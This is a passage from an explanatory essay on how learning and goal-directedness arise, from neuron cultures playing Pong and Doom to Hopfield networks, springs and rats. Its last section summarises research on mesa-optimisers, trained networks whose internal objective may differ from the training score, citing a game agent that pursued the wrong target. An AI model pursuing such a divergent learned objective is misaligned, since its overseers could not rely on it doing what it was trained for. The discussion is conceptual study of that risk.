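
The improvement was statistically clear but modest. Dividing the reported test statistics by the square root of the number of sessions gives the average improvement as a multiple of its standard deviation across sessions.

| Measure | Mouse neurons | Human neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Longer rallies | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Fewer missed first balls | 0.27 | 0.51 |

If the improvements followed a bell curve, a value of 0.27 would mean that about 60% of sessions improved, and a value of 0.89 that about 81% did, compared with 50% by chance.

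The cultures still played poorly. A later paper from the same group reports an average of 69 rallies per session. The eight seconds of noise and silence after each miss would take up about nine minutes of each 20-minute session, leaving an average rally of just over nine seconds.

Part of the human neurons' improvement was recovery from a bad start. In the first five minutes, they did worse than the random software and the chip without cells. Later, both types of neuron had longer rallies than all the controls, but the other measures were less consistent. For example, the mouse neurons did not miss the first ball significantly less often than the chip without cells.

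The statistics also overstate the certainty of the result because they treat each session as independent, although the 239 sessions with stimulated neurons came from only 20 cultures. The researchers did not assign the conditions at random.

#### Noise, silence and no feedback

In another 486 sessions, Kagan and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback, measuring each culture against its own performance at rest.

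| Condition | After a hit | After a miss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Regular burst | Random pulses, then a new ball in a random direction | Rallies got longer, and were the longest in the last 15 minutes |
| Silence | No burst | Silence for the same length of time, then a new ball in a random direction | No significant improvement, but longer rallies than with no feedback |
| No feedback | No burst | The ball bounces off the wall and play continues | No improvement |

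Cultures that could detect the ball but faced no consequences did not learn, so information about the ball is not enough for learning. Kagan and colleagues argue that the cultures learned more when a miss had less predictable results. Silence after a miss is completely predictable while it lasts, but they point out that the ball then moves in an unpredictable direction.

Kagan and colleagues' measurements of the neurons fit this argument less well. They used the variability of the neurons' activity as a rough measure of surprise. It rose after random pulses, as they had predicted, but was even higher after silence. If cultures learn to avoid surprise, they should have learned at least as much from silence as from noise. Kagan and colleagues accept that minimising average surprise may be too simple an account, and they call their results supportive but not conclusive.

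The stimulation condition was also the only one with random pulses, a higher voltage and a burst after each hit, so any of these could have caused the learning. Kagan and colleagues themselves suggest a mechanism that doesn't require neurons to avoid surprise. The rapid burst after a hit might stabilise the connections that produced it, while the random pulses might disrupt connections that produced a miss. This would be a form of differential persistence.

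Differential persistence works best when many configurations are acceptable. Many may be acceptable here, because even a rough link between the ball's height and the two motor regions would lengthen the rallies a little. However, if successful connections lasted longer, some of the benefit should have carried over to the next session, and Kagan and colleagues found no reliable learning from day to day. Perhaps the training changed only short-lived patterns of activity, or the neurons' spontaneous firing undid the changes between sessions.

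The feedback in the main experiment followed fixed rules, so steering by an outside algorithm is unlikely to explain the results. An algorithm chose among motor layouts in one pilot study, but the main experiment used a single layout.

To test whether unpredictability matters, researchers could follow each miss with the same number of pulses at the same voltage, but always in the same order. If cultures learn by avoiding unpredictability, they should largely stop avoiding this sequence once it becomes familiar. If differential persistence is responsible, the fixed sequence should work about as well as the random one, provided that it disrupts the connections equally. Researchers could also give regular bursts after misses and random pulses after hits. Cultures that avoid noise should then learn to miss.

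Experiments with pairs of cultures would also help, with one culture playing the game and the other receiving an exact copy of the first one's stimulation. If the second culture improved, control over its input could not be the cause. Kagan and colleagues recommend experiments of this general kind, in which the stimulation does not depend on the culture's behaviour.

#### The dispute over "sentience"

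The paper's title drew more criticism than its measurements did. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, describe a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community". Thirty researchers signed the letter. They objected to the words "intelligence" and "sentience", said the paper oversold its results, and pointed out that it left out relevant earlier work. They also worried that misunderstandings would distort ethical debates.

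Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant the terms to be modest and technical. The original paper defines sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They noted that researchers have counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence, and proposed that papers include glossaries. They accepted that the introduction had not cited the work in question, and said this was for lack of space.

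A technical definition of "sentience" is legitimate, but this one is so broad that it arguably covers Ashby's homeostat, which also adapted internally to external input. Most readers take the word to mean the ability to feel, which the experiment did not test.

Other critics questioned whether the cultures were playing a game at all. The NESS (2022), a sceptics' website, called Pong a metaphor for a simpler process, in which predictable stimulation reinforced chance firings in the right direction. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre that the work was useful and interesting, but that the cultures showed simple circuit responses. These critics did not dispute that the cultures changed, only how much the change resembles what a person does when playing Pong.

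#### A race against learning programs

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared DishBrain's results with those of three deep reinforcement learning programs, DQN, A2C and PPO. A culture played about 69 rallies in a session, so the researchers gave each program 70. They trained each program 150 times from different random starting points.

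The programs received an image of the game in one test and only the positions of the ball and paddle in another. In both tests, the human and mouse cultures had more hits per rally than all three programs over the last 15 minutes. Differences on the other measures were smaller. For example, when the programs received images, the human cultures missed significantly fewer first balls than PPO, but not significantly fewer than DQN or A2C.

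The comparison supports only the conclusion that the cultures improved more than the programs over 70 rallies. Deep reinforcement learning usually needs far more practice, and none of the programs significantly lengthened its rallies in either test, so the cultures were compared with programs that had hardly begun to learn. The image test also put the programs at a disadvantage by giving them only the difference between two successive frames, which the team found made them noticeably worse. The comparison does not help to choose between avoiding noise and differential persistence as explanations, since either could produce fast learning.

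### Coaching brain organoids

Scores at Pong can improve without neurons. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, mentions an experiment in which a lifeless gel, connected to the game by electrodes, also seemed to learn, and cites it as a reason for careful controls. The paper's own experiment, released in 2024 and published in *Cell Reports* in 2026, used a harder task and a strict definition of success.

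The experiment used organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from mouse stem cells. The task was to balance a virtual pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The pole soon falls without constant correction, whereas a motionless Pong paddle can still hit the ball by chance.

Before training, the researchers stimulated individual neurons to see which others responded. They then chose two input neurons, two output neurons and between 5 and 12 training neurons. The rate of stimulation at the inputs signalled the pole's angle, and the firing of the outputs determined the force on the cart. An attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees.

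The organoid received training signals only between attempts to balance the pole. After each attempt, the computer compared the average duration of the last five attempts with that of the last 20. If the five-attempt average was lower, it sent a signal lasting about 300 milliseconds to some of the training neurons. For example, an organoid that averaged 9 seconds over the last five attempts and 12 over the last 20 would receive a signal.

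In the random condition, the signal stimulated five training neurons in a random order. In the adaptive condition, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose a pair of neurons to stimulate. It kept a running estimate of how much each pair had helped and gave pairs credit for improvements that followed their use. In a third condition, the organoid received no signal.

Training ran in cycles of about 15 minutes, with 45 minutes of rest between them. A cycle counted as proficient if the best tenth of its attempts lasted more than 20.5 seconds. Robbins and colleagues set this threshold so that the best of their random computer controllers reached it only 1% of the time. The 2024 version reports the following results from 16 organoids. The numbers of proficient cycles are calculated from the percentages.

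| Training signal | Cycles | Proficient cycles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 3 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 3 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 21 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive in every cycle | 141 | 64 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* gives the published paper's main result as 46% with adaptive signals and 4.5% with random ones. ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* gives 2.3% for no signal, the same as in the earlier version.

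Comparing 46% with 4.5% is not quite fair, because the 46% comes from experiments that used adaptive signals in every cycle, while the random signals alternated with other conditions. Comparing 22.8% with 4.4% is fairer and still shows a fivefold difference.

#### What the coach contributed

These results are strong evidence for steering by an outside algorithm, and they count against the argument from noise. Much like the noise in DishBrain, the random signals were unpredictable and followed poor performance, but they produced only three proficient cycles out of 68, though they raised balancing times slightly compared with no signal. The organoids did much better with the adaptive algorithm, whose signals were more predictable because it tended to repeat pairs that had worked.

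Differential persistence alone has the same difficulty. If any disturbance after failure were enough to drive a useful search, random signals should have worked nearly as well as chosen ones. The random signals might have done better if they had lasted longer than 0.3 seconds, since DishBrain's noise lasted four seconds.

The random signals also involved five neurons, while the adaptive ones involved only two. Random pairs would have been a better control, because they would have differed from the adaptive signals only in how the computer chose them. Replaying the algorithm's choices from an earlier cycle would show whether the organoid needed the right signal at the right moment. Robbins and colleagues found that the same pair could improve performance at one time and reduce it at another, which suggests that timing matters.

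In the experiment with organoids, the training algorithm gave no training signals while the pole was up, so the corrections had to come from the tissue. In Bernstein Center Freiburg's *Controlling Biological Neuronal Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, the skill was in the learning program, which kept the activity of living neurons at a set level and adjusted its stimulation as they changed.

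The researchers preferred input neurons that quickly and reliably triggered firing in the output neurons, so something close to a reflex may have existed before training began. The strength of these direct connections between inputs and outputs accounted for about 45% of the variation in the experiments' best performance. Training may therefore have adjusted an existing reflex more than it built a new skill.

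A drug test supports the idea that learning required the tissue's own connections. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026), learning disappeared when the team added NBQX and APV, which block receptors for the messenger chemical glutamate. But NBQX blocks much of the ordinary signalling between neurons, so the organoid may have been unable to pass on the pole's angle, whether or not it could learn. Testing APV alone would be more informative, because the receptors it blocks are especially important for changing connections.

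The organoids did not retain what they had learned. After the 45 minutes of rest, their performance fell back to where it had started. But the algorithm tracked the value of each pair over a whole experiment. This may partly explain why adaptive signals worked better when every cycle used them, because the algorithm had more data to learn from even if the organoid had to start again. David Haussler, one of the project's leaders, thinks that lasting improvement will probably require organoids that combine several brain regions.

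The biologist Keith Hengen, who was not involved, described the organoids as having "no goals to pursue". The coach did have a target, and could push the tissue towards it for 15 minutes at a time. Whether a coached culture can have its own goal depends on what having a goal requires.

### Doom

In February 2026, Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain, released a video of human neurons on a chip playing the 1993 shooting game *Doom*. A reinforcement learning program converted events in the game into stimulation and the neurons' firing into actions. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the combined system did better than the program alone.

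This arrangement makes it hard to tell whether the neurons or the program is learning. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) quotes the developer, Sean Cole, warning that the part of the program that reads the neurons "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it can learn to play the game itself and make little use of the cells. Cole therefore added settings that replace the neurons' signals with random noise or silence.

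According to the project's documentation, *doom neuron*, the system learned nothing with either replacement. The version in the video also used a very simple decoder, which chose each action from a weighted sum of the neurons' pulses. These tests suggest that the neurons' signals carried information the program needed, but they do not show that the neurons learned. A network with fixed connections could also turn events in the game into distinct patterns of firing, and the program could learn to interpret them.

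According to the documentation, the cells are not fixed, because the same stimulation produced different responses at different points in training. Performance also reportedly kept improving when the team froze the part of the program that chooses the stimulation. However, a culture's responses can drift without any learning. A better control would replace the neurons with a simulated network that responds to stimulation in a similar way but cannot change its connections. If the system learned just as well, the outside program's steering would be enough to explain the result.

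## How settling and memory let many local drives act together

In the experiments with living neurons, something outside the culture always detected success or failure. A network can also improve without such outside feedback. Each unit only has to change its state when it conflicts with its neighbours and slowly adjust its connections to suit whatever state it is in. If something also disturbs the network from time to time, the network can become much better at resolving conflicts between its units, even though no unit receives a signal about the whole network.

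### How a Hopfield network settles

The simplest model of this is the Hopfield network, which the American physicist John Hopfield introduced in 1982. Each of its N units has a state, s, of +1 or −1. A connection of strength w_ij joins units i and j. The two units avoid conflict by taking the same state if w_ij is positive and opposite states if it is negative. The connections are symmetric, so w_ij equals w_ji, and no unit connects to itself.

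The satisfaction of unit i is

u_i = Σ_j w_ij s_i s_j

At each step, the network picks one unit at random. If its satisfaction is negative, the unit flips to the other state. This is a local drive because the unit responds only to its own connections and the states of the units they link it to.

The energy of the whole network is

E = −½ Σ_i Σ_j w_ij s_i s_j

This is minus half the sum of all the units' satisfactions. The factor of ½ is there because the double sum counts every connection twice.

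Suppose a unit has a satisfaction of −3. When it flips, every term that contains its state changes sign, so its satisfaction becomes +3. Those terms used to add 3 to the energy and now subtract 3, and no other terms change, so the energy falls by 6. Every flip therefore lowers the energy, and because the network has a finite number of states, the flipping must eventually stop. According to *Learning About Learning* (2026), the number of steps before it stops is roughly proportional to the number of units.

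The argument depends on symmetry. If unit A avoids conflict by matching unit B, but B avoids conflict by differing from A, each flip by one unit makes the other flip, and the pair never settles.

### Why some conflicts remain

Suppose three units are all connected with a strength of −1, so each has a drive to differ from the other two. Each unit has only two possible states, so at least two units must agree. If all three agree, the energy is 3. If one differs from the others, the energy is −1, the lowest possible. The unit that differs then has a satisfaction of 2, while the other two have a satisfaction of 0. The best configuration for the network as a whole may therefore not suit all its units equally.

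Large networks also get stuck in configurations much worse than the best one. Watson, Mills and Buckley, in *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components*, study a network of 100 units in 20 modules of five. Connections have a strength of 1 within a module and 0.01 between modules. Since all the connections are positive, the best configurations are the two in which all 100 units agree, with an energy of −247.5.

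The network rarely finds them. Once the five units of a module agree with each other, no unit will flip alone, because its four connections within the module pull with a total strength of 4, while its 95 connections to other modules pull with at most 0.95. Each module can therefore get stuck in either state, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, stable configurations. If each module's state were random, the average energy would be −200.

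### Disturb, settle, strengthen

Watson and his colleagues found that such a network can learn to escape this trap through a simple procedure:

1. Set every unit to a random state.
2. Let the network settle.
3. Change every connection by δs_i s_j, where δ is a small learning rate. The connection rises by δ if its two units agree and falls by δ if they differ.
4. Repeat these steps hundreds or thousands of times.

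They call the result a "self-modelling" network, because its connections come to model its own behaviour. In *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (2025), Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese prefer "self-optimisation", which avoids a dispute about whether the network contains a model.

The researchers always score a configuration by its energy under the original connections, so the network has to find better configurations to improve its score and cannot do it just by weakening the connections that cause conflict.

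The third step is a form of Hebbian learning, which designers usually build into a network. Watson and colleagues show that it also follows from the units' local drives. If a connection changes by Δ, the satisfaction of each unit it joins changes by Δs_i s_j, which is positive only if Δ has the same sign as s_i s_j. A unit that adjusts its connections only to reduce its own present conflict will therefore change them in the Hebbian direction. Watson and colleagues attribute the improvement to "many essentially uncoordinated agents acting selfishly". Unlike a reward shared between units, the network's energy does not have to be calculated.

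#### How learning widens a basin

The basin of a configuration is the set of starting states from which the network settles into it. Suppose the network settles into a configuration x and learns there once. From then on, whenever the network is in some state s, unit i feels an extra pull of

δ x_i Σ_j x_j s_j

where the sum runs over all the other units. If 60 of the other 99 units match x and 39 do not, the sum is 21, so the unit feels a pull of 21δ towards its own state in x. Some starting states that used to lead elsewhere will now lead to x. Its basin widens, and other basins shrink.

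The configurations that the network visits most often gain the most from learning. In symmetric networks these tend to be good ones, because low-energy configurations usually have wide basins. In the modular network, for example, the two best configurations make up only 0.0002% of the stable ones, but before any learning the network settled into them in 0.08% of rounds, about 400 times as often as it would have if all basins were the same size. *Neural coordination can be enhanced by occasional interruption of normal firing patterns* (2014) also relies on the link between low energy and wide basins in its model of spiking neurons.

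#### Configurations the network has never visited

After many rounds, each connection has changed in proportion to the average of s_i s_j, so it records how often its two units agreed. The connections do not store whole configurations separately. If the network could only remember configurations it had visited, it would have to find the best one by luck before it could learn it.

Suppose the weak connections between modules make any two modules agree in 55% of settled configurations and differ in 45%. The average of s_i s_j for two units in different modules is then 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.002, a hundred rounds would raise the average connection between modules from 0.01 to 0.03. Connections throughout the network change in this way, and together they favour the configuration in which all 20 modules agree, even if the network has never been in it.

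The process also speeds up over time, because stronger connections make the modules agree more often. Suppose the connections between modules reach 0.05, and 19 modules agree while one differs. The other modules then pull each unit in the differing module with a strength of 4.75, while its own module pulls it with a strength of only 4. One unit flips, which weakens the module's own pull on the remaining four, so they flip too.

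Engineers who use Hopfield networks as memories consider this blending a fault. A network of 100 units can store only about 14 patterns reliably, and beyond that it starts to produce mixtures of them. But when the patterns are partial solutions to the same problem, a mixture can combine the good parts of several. The network gains some information from every mediocre configuration it settles into, unlike the homeostat, which kept no information from wirings that failed.

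### How much the networks improved

Watson and colleagues tested the procedure on the modular network and on a random one, in which each of 120 units had about eight connections with strengths of +1 or −1. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

| | Modular network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 100 | 120 |
| Learning rate | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Rounds of learning | 150 | 500 |
| Before learning | 0.08% of rounds reached a best configuration | Settled into many different configurations |
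| After learning | 95.8% of rounds reached a best configuration | The most common result was better than 99.56% of those found before |

The modular network took about 1,010 rounds on average to first reach a best configuration without learning, and about 76 with learning. A network without learning would have had only about a 7% chance of reaching one within 76 rounds, so in most runs the basin must have widened before the network's first visit.

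The modular network suits the method unusually well because its solution consists of pairs that agree, which are what the learning rule detects. The random network is a fairer test, and the improvement there was still large, although the comparison does not show how close the result was to the best possible one.

The procedure also works with connections copied from an animal. *The distribution of inhibitory neurons in the C. elegans connectome facilitates self-optimization* (2020) applies it to the wiring of a small worm's nervous system, with 1,000 rounds each before, during and after learning. The simulated network settled at lower energies after learning. This does not show that the worm's nervous system uses the procedure. For that, its neurons would have to undergo repeated disturbances and slow Hebbian changes.

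### When the procedure fails

Learning must be slow enough for the network to sample many configurations. If two modules agree 55% of the time, disagreements will outnumber agreements in about 38% of nine-round samples but only about 8% of 201-round samples. A network that learns too fast strengthens chance patterns from the first few rounds, which makes them recur.

Watson, Buckley and Mills's *The Effect of Hebbian Learning on Optimisation in Hopfield Networks* illustrates this with an experiment on a ring of 100 units, joined by positive connections that were generally stronger between close neighbours. At first the ring settled into many patches of agreeing units. At a learning rate of 0.00003, the patches gradually merged over 5,000 rounds until the whole ring agreed. At twice that rate, the ring eventually settled into the same two opposed patches from every starting configuration.

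Without disturbances, the network would reinforce the first configuration it settled into. Disturbances that come too often are also harmful, because the network then spends much of its time learning from unsettled states.

When the connections between modules are very weak, two modules agree in barely more than half of the settled configurations, and the network needs an enormous number of rounds to detect that they agree more often than not. Failure also matters less here, because full agreement lowers the energy only slightly. Watson and colleagues found that learning helped most when the connections were of intermediate strength, where the learning network reached a best configuration about 100 times sooner.

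Even a successful run may not end in the best configuration. Weber and colleagues stress that the outcome depends on the original connections and the learning rate, and they see this variety as useful. In their view, the procedure meets the conditions for a creative process because it can produce configurations that are both new and valuable, where "valuable" again means low in energy under the original connections. Changing the learning rate or the frequency of disturbances changes what the procedure produces.

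### Springs that give way

Hopfield networks are abstract, and a programmer has to supply the learning rule. *Natural Induction* (Buckley, Lewens and colleagues, 2024) simulates a physical system that needs no such rule. It consists of masses that slide on a plane and are joined by springs. The masses quickly settle where the forces balance, but many springs remain stretched or compressed because no arrangement relaxes them all.

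Real springs are also slightly plastic. A spring with a natural length of 10 that stays stretched to 12 will slowly lengthen towards 12. In the simulation, the natural length l changes at the rate

dl/dt = c(r − l)

where r is the present distance between the two masses and c is a small constant. This reduces the strain in the present arrangement, just as Hebbian learning reduces the conflict in the present configuration.

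In a system of 15 masses, the team let the springs deform while the masses rested in one arbitrary arrangement. The springs formed a memory of that arrangement, although it was not a particularly good one, and more than 98% of random starts then led back to it.

The team then repeatedly disturbed a system of 300 masses, so that the springs deformed a little in each of many arrangements. To score the result, the researchers moved the masses to their new positions in a copy of the system with the original springs and let the copy settle. The energies were lower than any the original system had reached from the same starting points. In ten runs, the median result was 3.4 standard deviations below the original average, on a logarithmic scale. If the original energies follow a bell curve on that scale, about one in 3,000 random starts would give a result this good.

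Another experiment separated the problem from the part that learns. Perfectly elastic springs, which never changed, set the problem. Weaker plastic springs joined the same masses and deformed as before. When the disturbances stopped, the plastic springs gradually adjusted until they exerted no force, which left the masses in an arrangement the elastic springs alone could hold. The average result was again about three standard deviations better than without the plastic springs. In a version where each mass had only two possible positions, eight runs out of ten were more than four standard deviations better.

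Buckley and colleagues call this process natural induction because the springs generalise from their past arrangements. They contrast it with Ashby's machines, which reorganise until they are stable but do not get better at finding solutions. They conclude that natural selection is not the only process that can produce adaptation without a designer. The simulations support this as a possibility, given the team's definition of adaptation as solving problems better with experience. The team does not claim that the necessary conditions are common in nature. They did not test asymmetric interactions, such as those between predators and prey, but they suspect that the process does not require symmetry.

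*Evolution by natural induction* (Watson, Levin and Lewens, 2025) extends the idea to evolution, where the connections might be interactions between genes or between species. A team led by the bioengineer Manu Prakash has also built mechanical circuits that learn, using "adaptive directed springs" (Stanford HAI, *"Steampunk" Self-Learning Mechanical Circuits That Adapt to Their Environments*, 2025). The team invented these springs for the purpose, so the circuits do not show that ordinary materials would learn without a designer.

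### Whether the whole acquires a goal

After learning, the modular network reaches full agreement from about 96% of random starts, so it fits the provisional definition of goal-directed behaviour. But the ring that learned too fast also returns to one configuration from every start, as a marble does in a bowl, so convergence alone is not enough to show that a system has a goal.

*Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components* says that the process does not require the whole system to have "any motivations to adapt holistically". Watson (2023) goes further in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*. He argues that a whole has goal-directed behaviour beyond that of its parts if its organisation lets the parts do what they already tend to do, but better. The sign of this is "delayed gratification", in which the system goes through more conflict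 for a while and ends up with less.

After training, the modular network can follow a route that its units' original drives do not explain but that leaves those drives better satisfied. Suppose 19 modules agree and one differs, and the five units of the odd module flip one after another. Measured by the original connections, the energy rises to 6.1 and then 8.2 above its starting level, falls to 6.3 and then 0.4 above it, and ends 9.5 below it. The original network cannot take the first of these steps. The trained network, with connections of 0.05 between modules, takes all five.

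An obvious objection is that nothing is delayed. With the learned connections included, every flip goes downhill, so the trained network is settling like any other. It appears to make a sacrifice only because the observer still measures it by the original connections, which no longer govern its behaviour on their own. Watson raises this objection himself, writing, "Perhaps it is just different." He makes a similar point about balls that come to rest partway down a slope, writing, "Maybe they are supposed to get stuck."

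Watson answers that the standard comes from the parts. Given what each part tends to do, how well a configuration satisfies those tendencies is an objective matter. This makes the measure less arbitrary, but the observer still has choices to make. Watson admits that he has to presume what counts as normal behaviour for the parts, and someone also has to decide how to add up their satisfactions. In the network of three units, the lowest-energy configurations suit one unit better than the other two, and no unit has a drive to lower the total energy.

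Of the two spring experiments, the one with separate elastic springs is better evidence that the improvement belongs to the system and not only to the observer's records. The elastic springs set the problem and pulled on the masses throughout, so low energy meant that the system was under little strain at the time. In the system of 300 masses with only plastic springs, the original lengths disappeared as the springs deformed. The researchers needed a copy to measure the original energy, so by the end that energy described the copy.

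*Mind Everywhere* instead counts a collection of parts as an agent if the parts are integrated enough to achieve goals that differ in scale or kind from those of the parts. Agreement among 100 units is larger in scale than anything one unit responds to, but it could be a by-product of the units' drives rather than a goal. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) considers when it is useful to explain living things by goals. Such explanations can be shorter and need less computation, but they risk leaving things out. Predicting that the modular network will reach agreement is much easier than following its 4,950 connections, but the prediction leaves out the learning rate, which determines whether the network ends up in a good configuration or an arbitrary one.

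The lack of an outside world is a more serious gap. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the elastic springs can stand for an environment and the plastic ones for an organism. But both kinds of spring act on the same masses, so the "organism" has direct contact with every part of its problem. It doesn't need to sense anything or act on something that might respond unexpectedly. The team acknowledges that it has not studied problems with hidden parts.

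The trained network may also be unable to adapt if its problem changes. Suppose that, after long training, someone reversed the original connections between modules from 0.01 to −0.01, so that modules now avoided conflict by differing. Learned connections close to 1 would far outweigh this change. The network would keep returning to full agreement even though agreement now caused conflict, and each return would reinforce that state.

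## Search carried out inside the trained system

The homeostat could detect a bad wiring only by using it, and an evolution strategy has to run every altered copy of a model to score it. Some systems can test an option without acting on it. Evolution or training has already searched over the settings of such a system, and the system then runs its own search while it operates. This second search needs a standard for preferring one imagined result to another.

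### Trying options in thought

The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that every real gain in knowledge starts with blind variation, followed by the selection and retention of what works. An animal that cannot see has to find its way around an obstacle by bumping into it. An animal with eyes can scan the obstacle, and one that remembers the place can work out a route without looking. Campbell called searching by sight or memory "vicarious" because it stands in for a more dangerous search in the world. A vicarious search also needs a substitute for the danger itself. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poison before the poison can kill it.

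The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar point about people, who can discard a mistaken hypothesis instead of dying from acting on it. Daniel Dennett developed the idea by describing a series of imaginary creatures. "Darwinian" creatures are born with fixed behaviour, and those with the wrong behaviour die. "Skinnerian" creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. "Popperian" creatures first test possible actions against an inner model of the world and perform only those that pass. In this scheme, a network trained with REINFORCE learns like a Skinnerian creature, however it selects actions once trained.

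As Dennett points out, an inner model helps only if it contains accurate information about the world. Suppose nine out of ten possible actions would injure an animal. If the animal chooses at random, it suffers nine injuries on average before it finds a good action. If it first checks each possible action against a model that is right 90% of the time, half the actions that pass will be good, so it suffers one injury on average. A model that is right half the time would not help.

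### Rats at a choice point

In the 1930s, the psychologists Karl Muenzinger and Edward Tolman studied rats that stopped at a fork in a maze and looked back and forth between the paths before choosing one. They called this vicarious trial and error. Rats do it most while they are still working out which path to take, and less as the route becomes a habit. But looking back and forth could be only hesitation.

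Adam Johnson and David Redish found stronger evidence in 2007 by recording from groups of cells in the hippocampus, a brain region used in memory and navigation. Many of these cells fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place, so a computer can estimate the rat's position from which cells are firing. While a rat paused at the choice point, the estimated position ran ahead of its body along one path and then along the other. Matthijs van der Meer and Redish later found that some cells that respond to food rewards also fired at the choice point, before the rat had received any food. The rat's brain therefore seems to have both parts of a search, the candidates and a way to evaluate them.

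However, Abraham Vollan and colleagues reported in 2025 that similar sweeps alternate between left and right even when a rat runs in the open with no paths to choose between. Some sweeps pointed to places the rat could not reach, and the alternation continued during sleep. The sweeps may therefore be a routine scan of the surroundings. A sweep is a trial in thought only if it affects the rat's choice. Rats with a damaged hippocampus look back and forth less, but the damage also impairs their memory for places. A better experiment would interrupt the sweeps along only one path and check whether the rats' choices changed.

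### Optimisers that produce optimisers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as actions or plans, for those that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers are not optimisers either. Training searched for connection strengths that give few errors, but the finished network turns an image into a label without searching.

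A training algorithm is an optimiser, and the network it produces may be one too. In that case, Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that "mesa" is a Greek prefix meaning the opposite of "meta". The standard that the network uses in its own search is its mesa-objective, which may differ from the score used in training. The video-game agent that ran to the right instead of to the coin shows how the two could differ, although nobody showed that this agent ran an inner search.

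In 2019, the AI researcher Abram Demski distinguished two processes that people often call optimisation: selection, which generates and evaluates many candidates before settling on one, and control, which influences a single course of events as it unfolds. A program that compares a thousand routes on a map is selecting, while a thermostat is controlling because it responds only to the room's actual temperature. A chess program does both, since it selects among thousands of imagined continuations in order to control one real game. The homeostat is harder to classify because it tries many wirings, as selection does, but can test each one only by operating with it.

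The definition of a mesa-optimiser covers only selection, in which a network compares candidates. Demski pointed out that a trained network might be a very effective controller without comparing any. Both kinds of network could reach the same outcome from many starting points, so the provisional definition of goal-directed behaviour does not distinguish between them.

### Whether training favours inner search

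Hubinger and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, consider how the task and the base optimiser affect the chance that training will produce a mesa-optimiser. The researcher John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, develops their argument. It has four main premises:

1. The training problems are so varied that the system cannot memorise a response to each.
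2. Training favours compact solutions.
3. One general search procedure is more compact than separate rules for every kind of problem.
4. The system has the structure and the time to run a search.

If all four are true, training should tend to produce inner search.

The first premise holds for many modern systems. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis adds that agents in the real world often face problems unlike any they have met before. If failure is fatal, such problems directly favour general methods, whether or not those methods are compact.

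Wentworth supports the second premise by counting settings. In a network with 1,000 two-way switches, for example, a solution that needs particular positions for 100 of them leaves the other 900 free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ combinations implement it. A solution that needs 110 has only 2⁸⁹⁰, about a thousand times fewer, so a random search is about a thousand times less likely to find it.

Ivan Vendrov disputes this step. He thinks networks generalise because training favours small connection strengths, which is not the same as favouring short descriptions. He also argues that if most settings were free, engineers should be able to shrink a large language model by a factor of 10 to 100, but in 2022 performance fell sharply when models were shrunk by a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replies that having half the directions free would already be a lot, and that the free directions need not match individual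 connections that an engineer could delete. He also has some mathematics suggesting that small connection strengths and short descriptions may go together.

The third premise depends on how many kinds of problem there are. Suppose a set of specialised rules takes 1,000 parameters for each kind, while a search procedure takes 50,000 parameters plus 100 for each kind. The rules are more compact for up to 55 kinds of problem, and search is more compact beyond that. A search procedure can also reuse itself. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first use the same method to plan the drive to Sacramento.

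Wentworth argues that good search rarely means listing complete plans and testing each one. If it did, the fourth premise would look implausible, because thirty moves with four options each give 4³⁰, or more than a billion billion, possible sequences. A person planning a trip to the shops starts with the tightest constraint, perhaps a free hour in the calendar, and ignores the rest until later. A program searching a maze can ignore the walls at first and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide. Such shortcuts often depend on the environment but not on the goal, so they will also help with the next goal.

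Wentworth defines general-purpose search by what it can do. It takes in any problem or goal from a wide range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Oliver Sourbut objects that this definition may include a formula that calculates the answer in one step. He would reserve the word "search" for processes that propose options and weigh them.

#### A bundle of heuristics

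The main alternative to inner search is a large collection of heuristics, rules of thumb that each suit certain situations. Heuristics need less computation when the system acts, and a big enough collection may cover nearly everything the system encounters. In 2024, a team at Google DeepMind trained a chess network on moves evaluated by a strong chess program. Without any outside search program, the network reached a rating of 2,895 in online blitz games against humans. That rating is consistent with either millions of heuristics or looking ahead internally.

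Vendrov had argued that training does not select for inner search, but Wentworth's examples of ways to generate heuristics moved him substantially towards expecting it. He thought inner search was more likely in recurrent networks, which can apply the same step repeatedly. Heuristics and search are also compatible, because efficient search relies on heuristics to decide where to look.

#### Varied training

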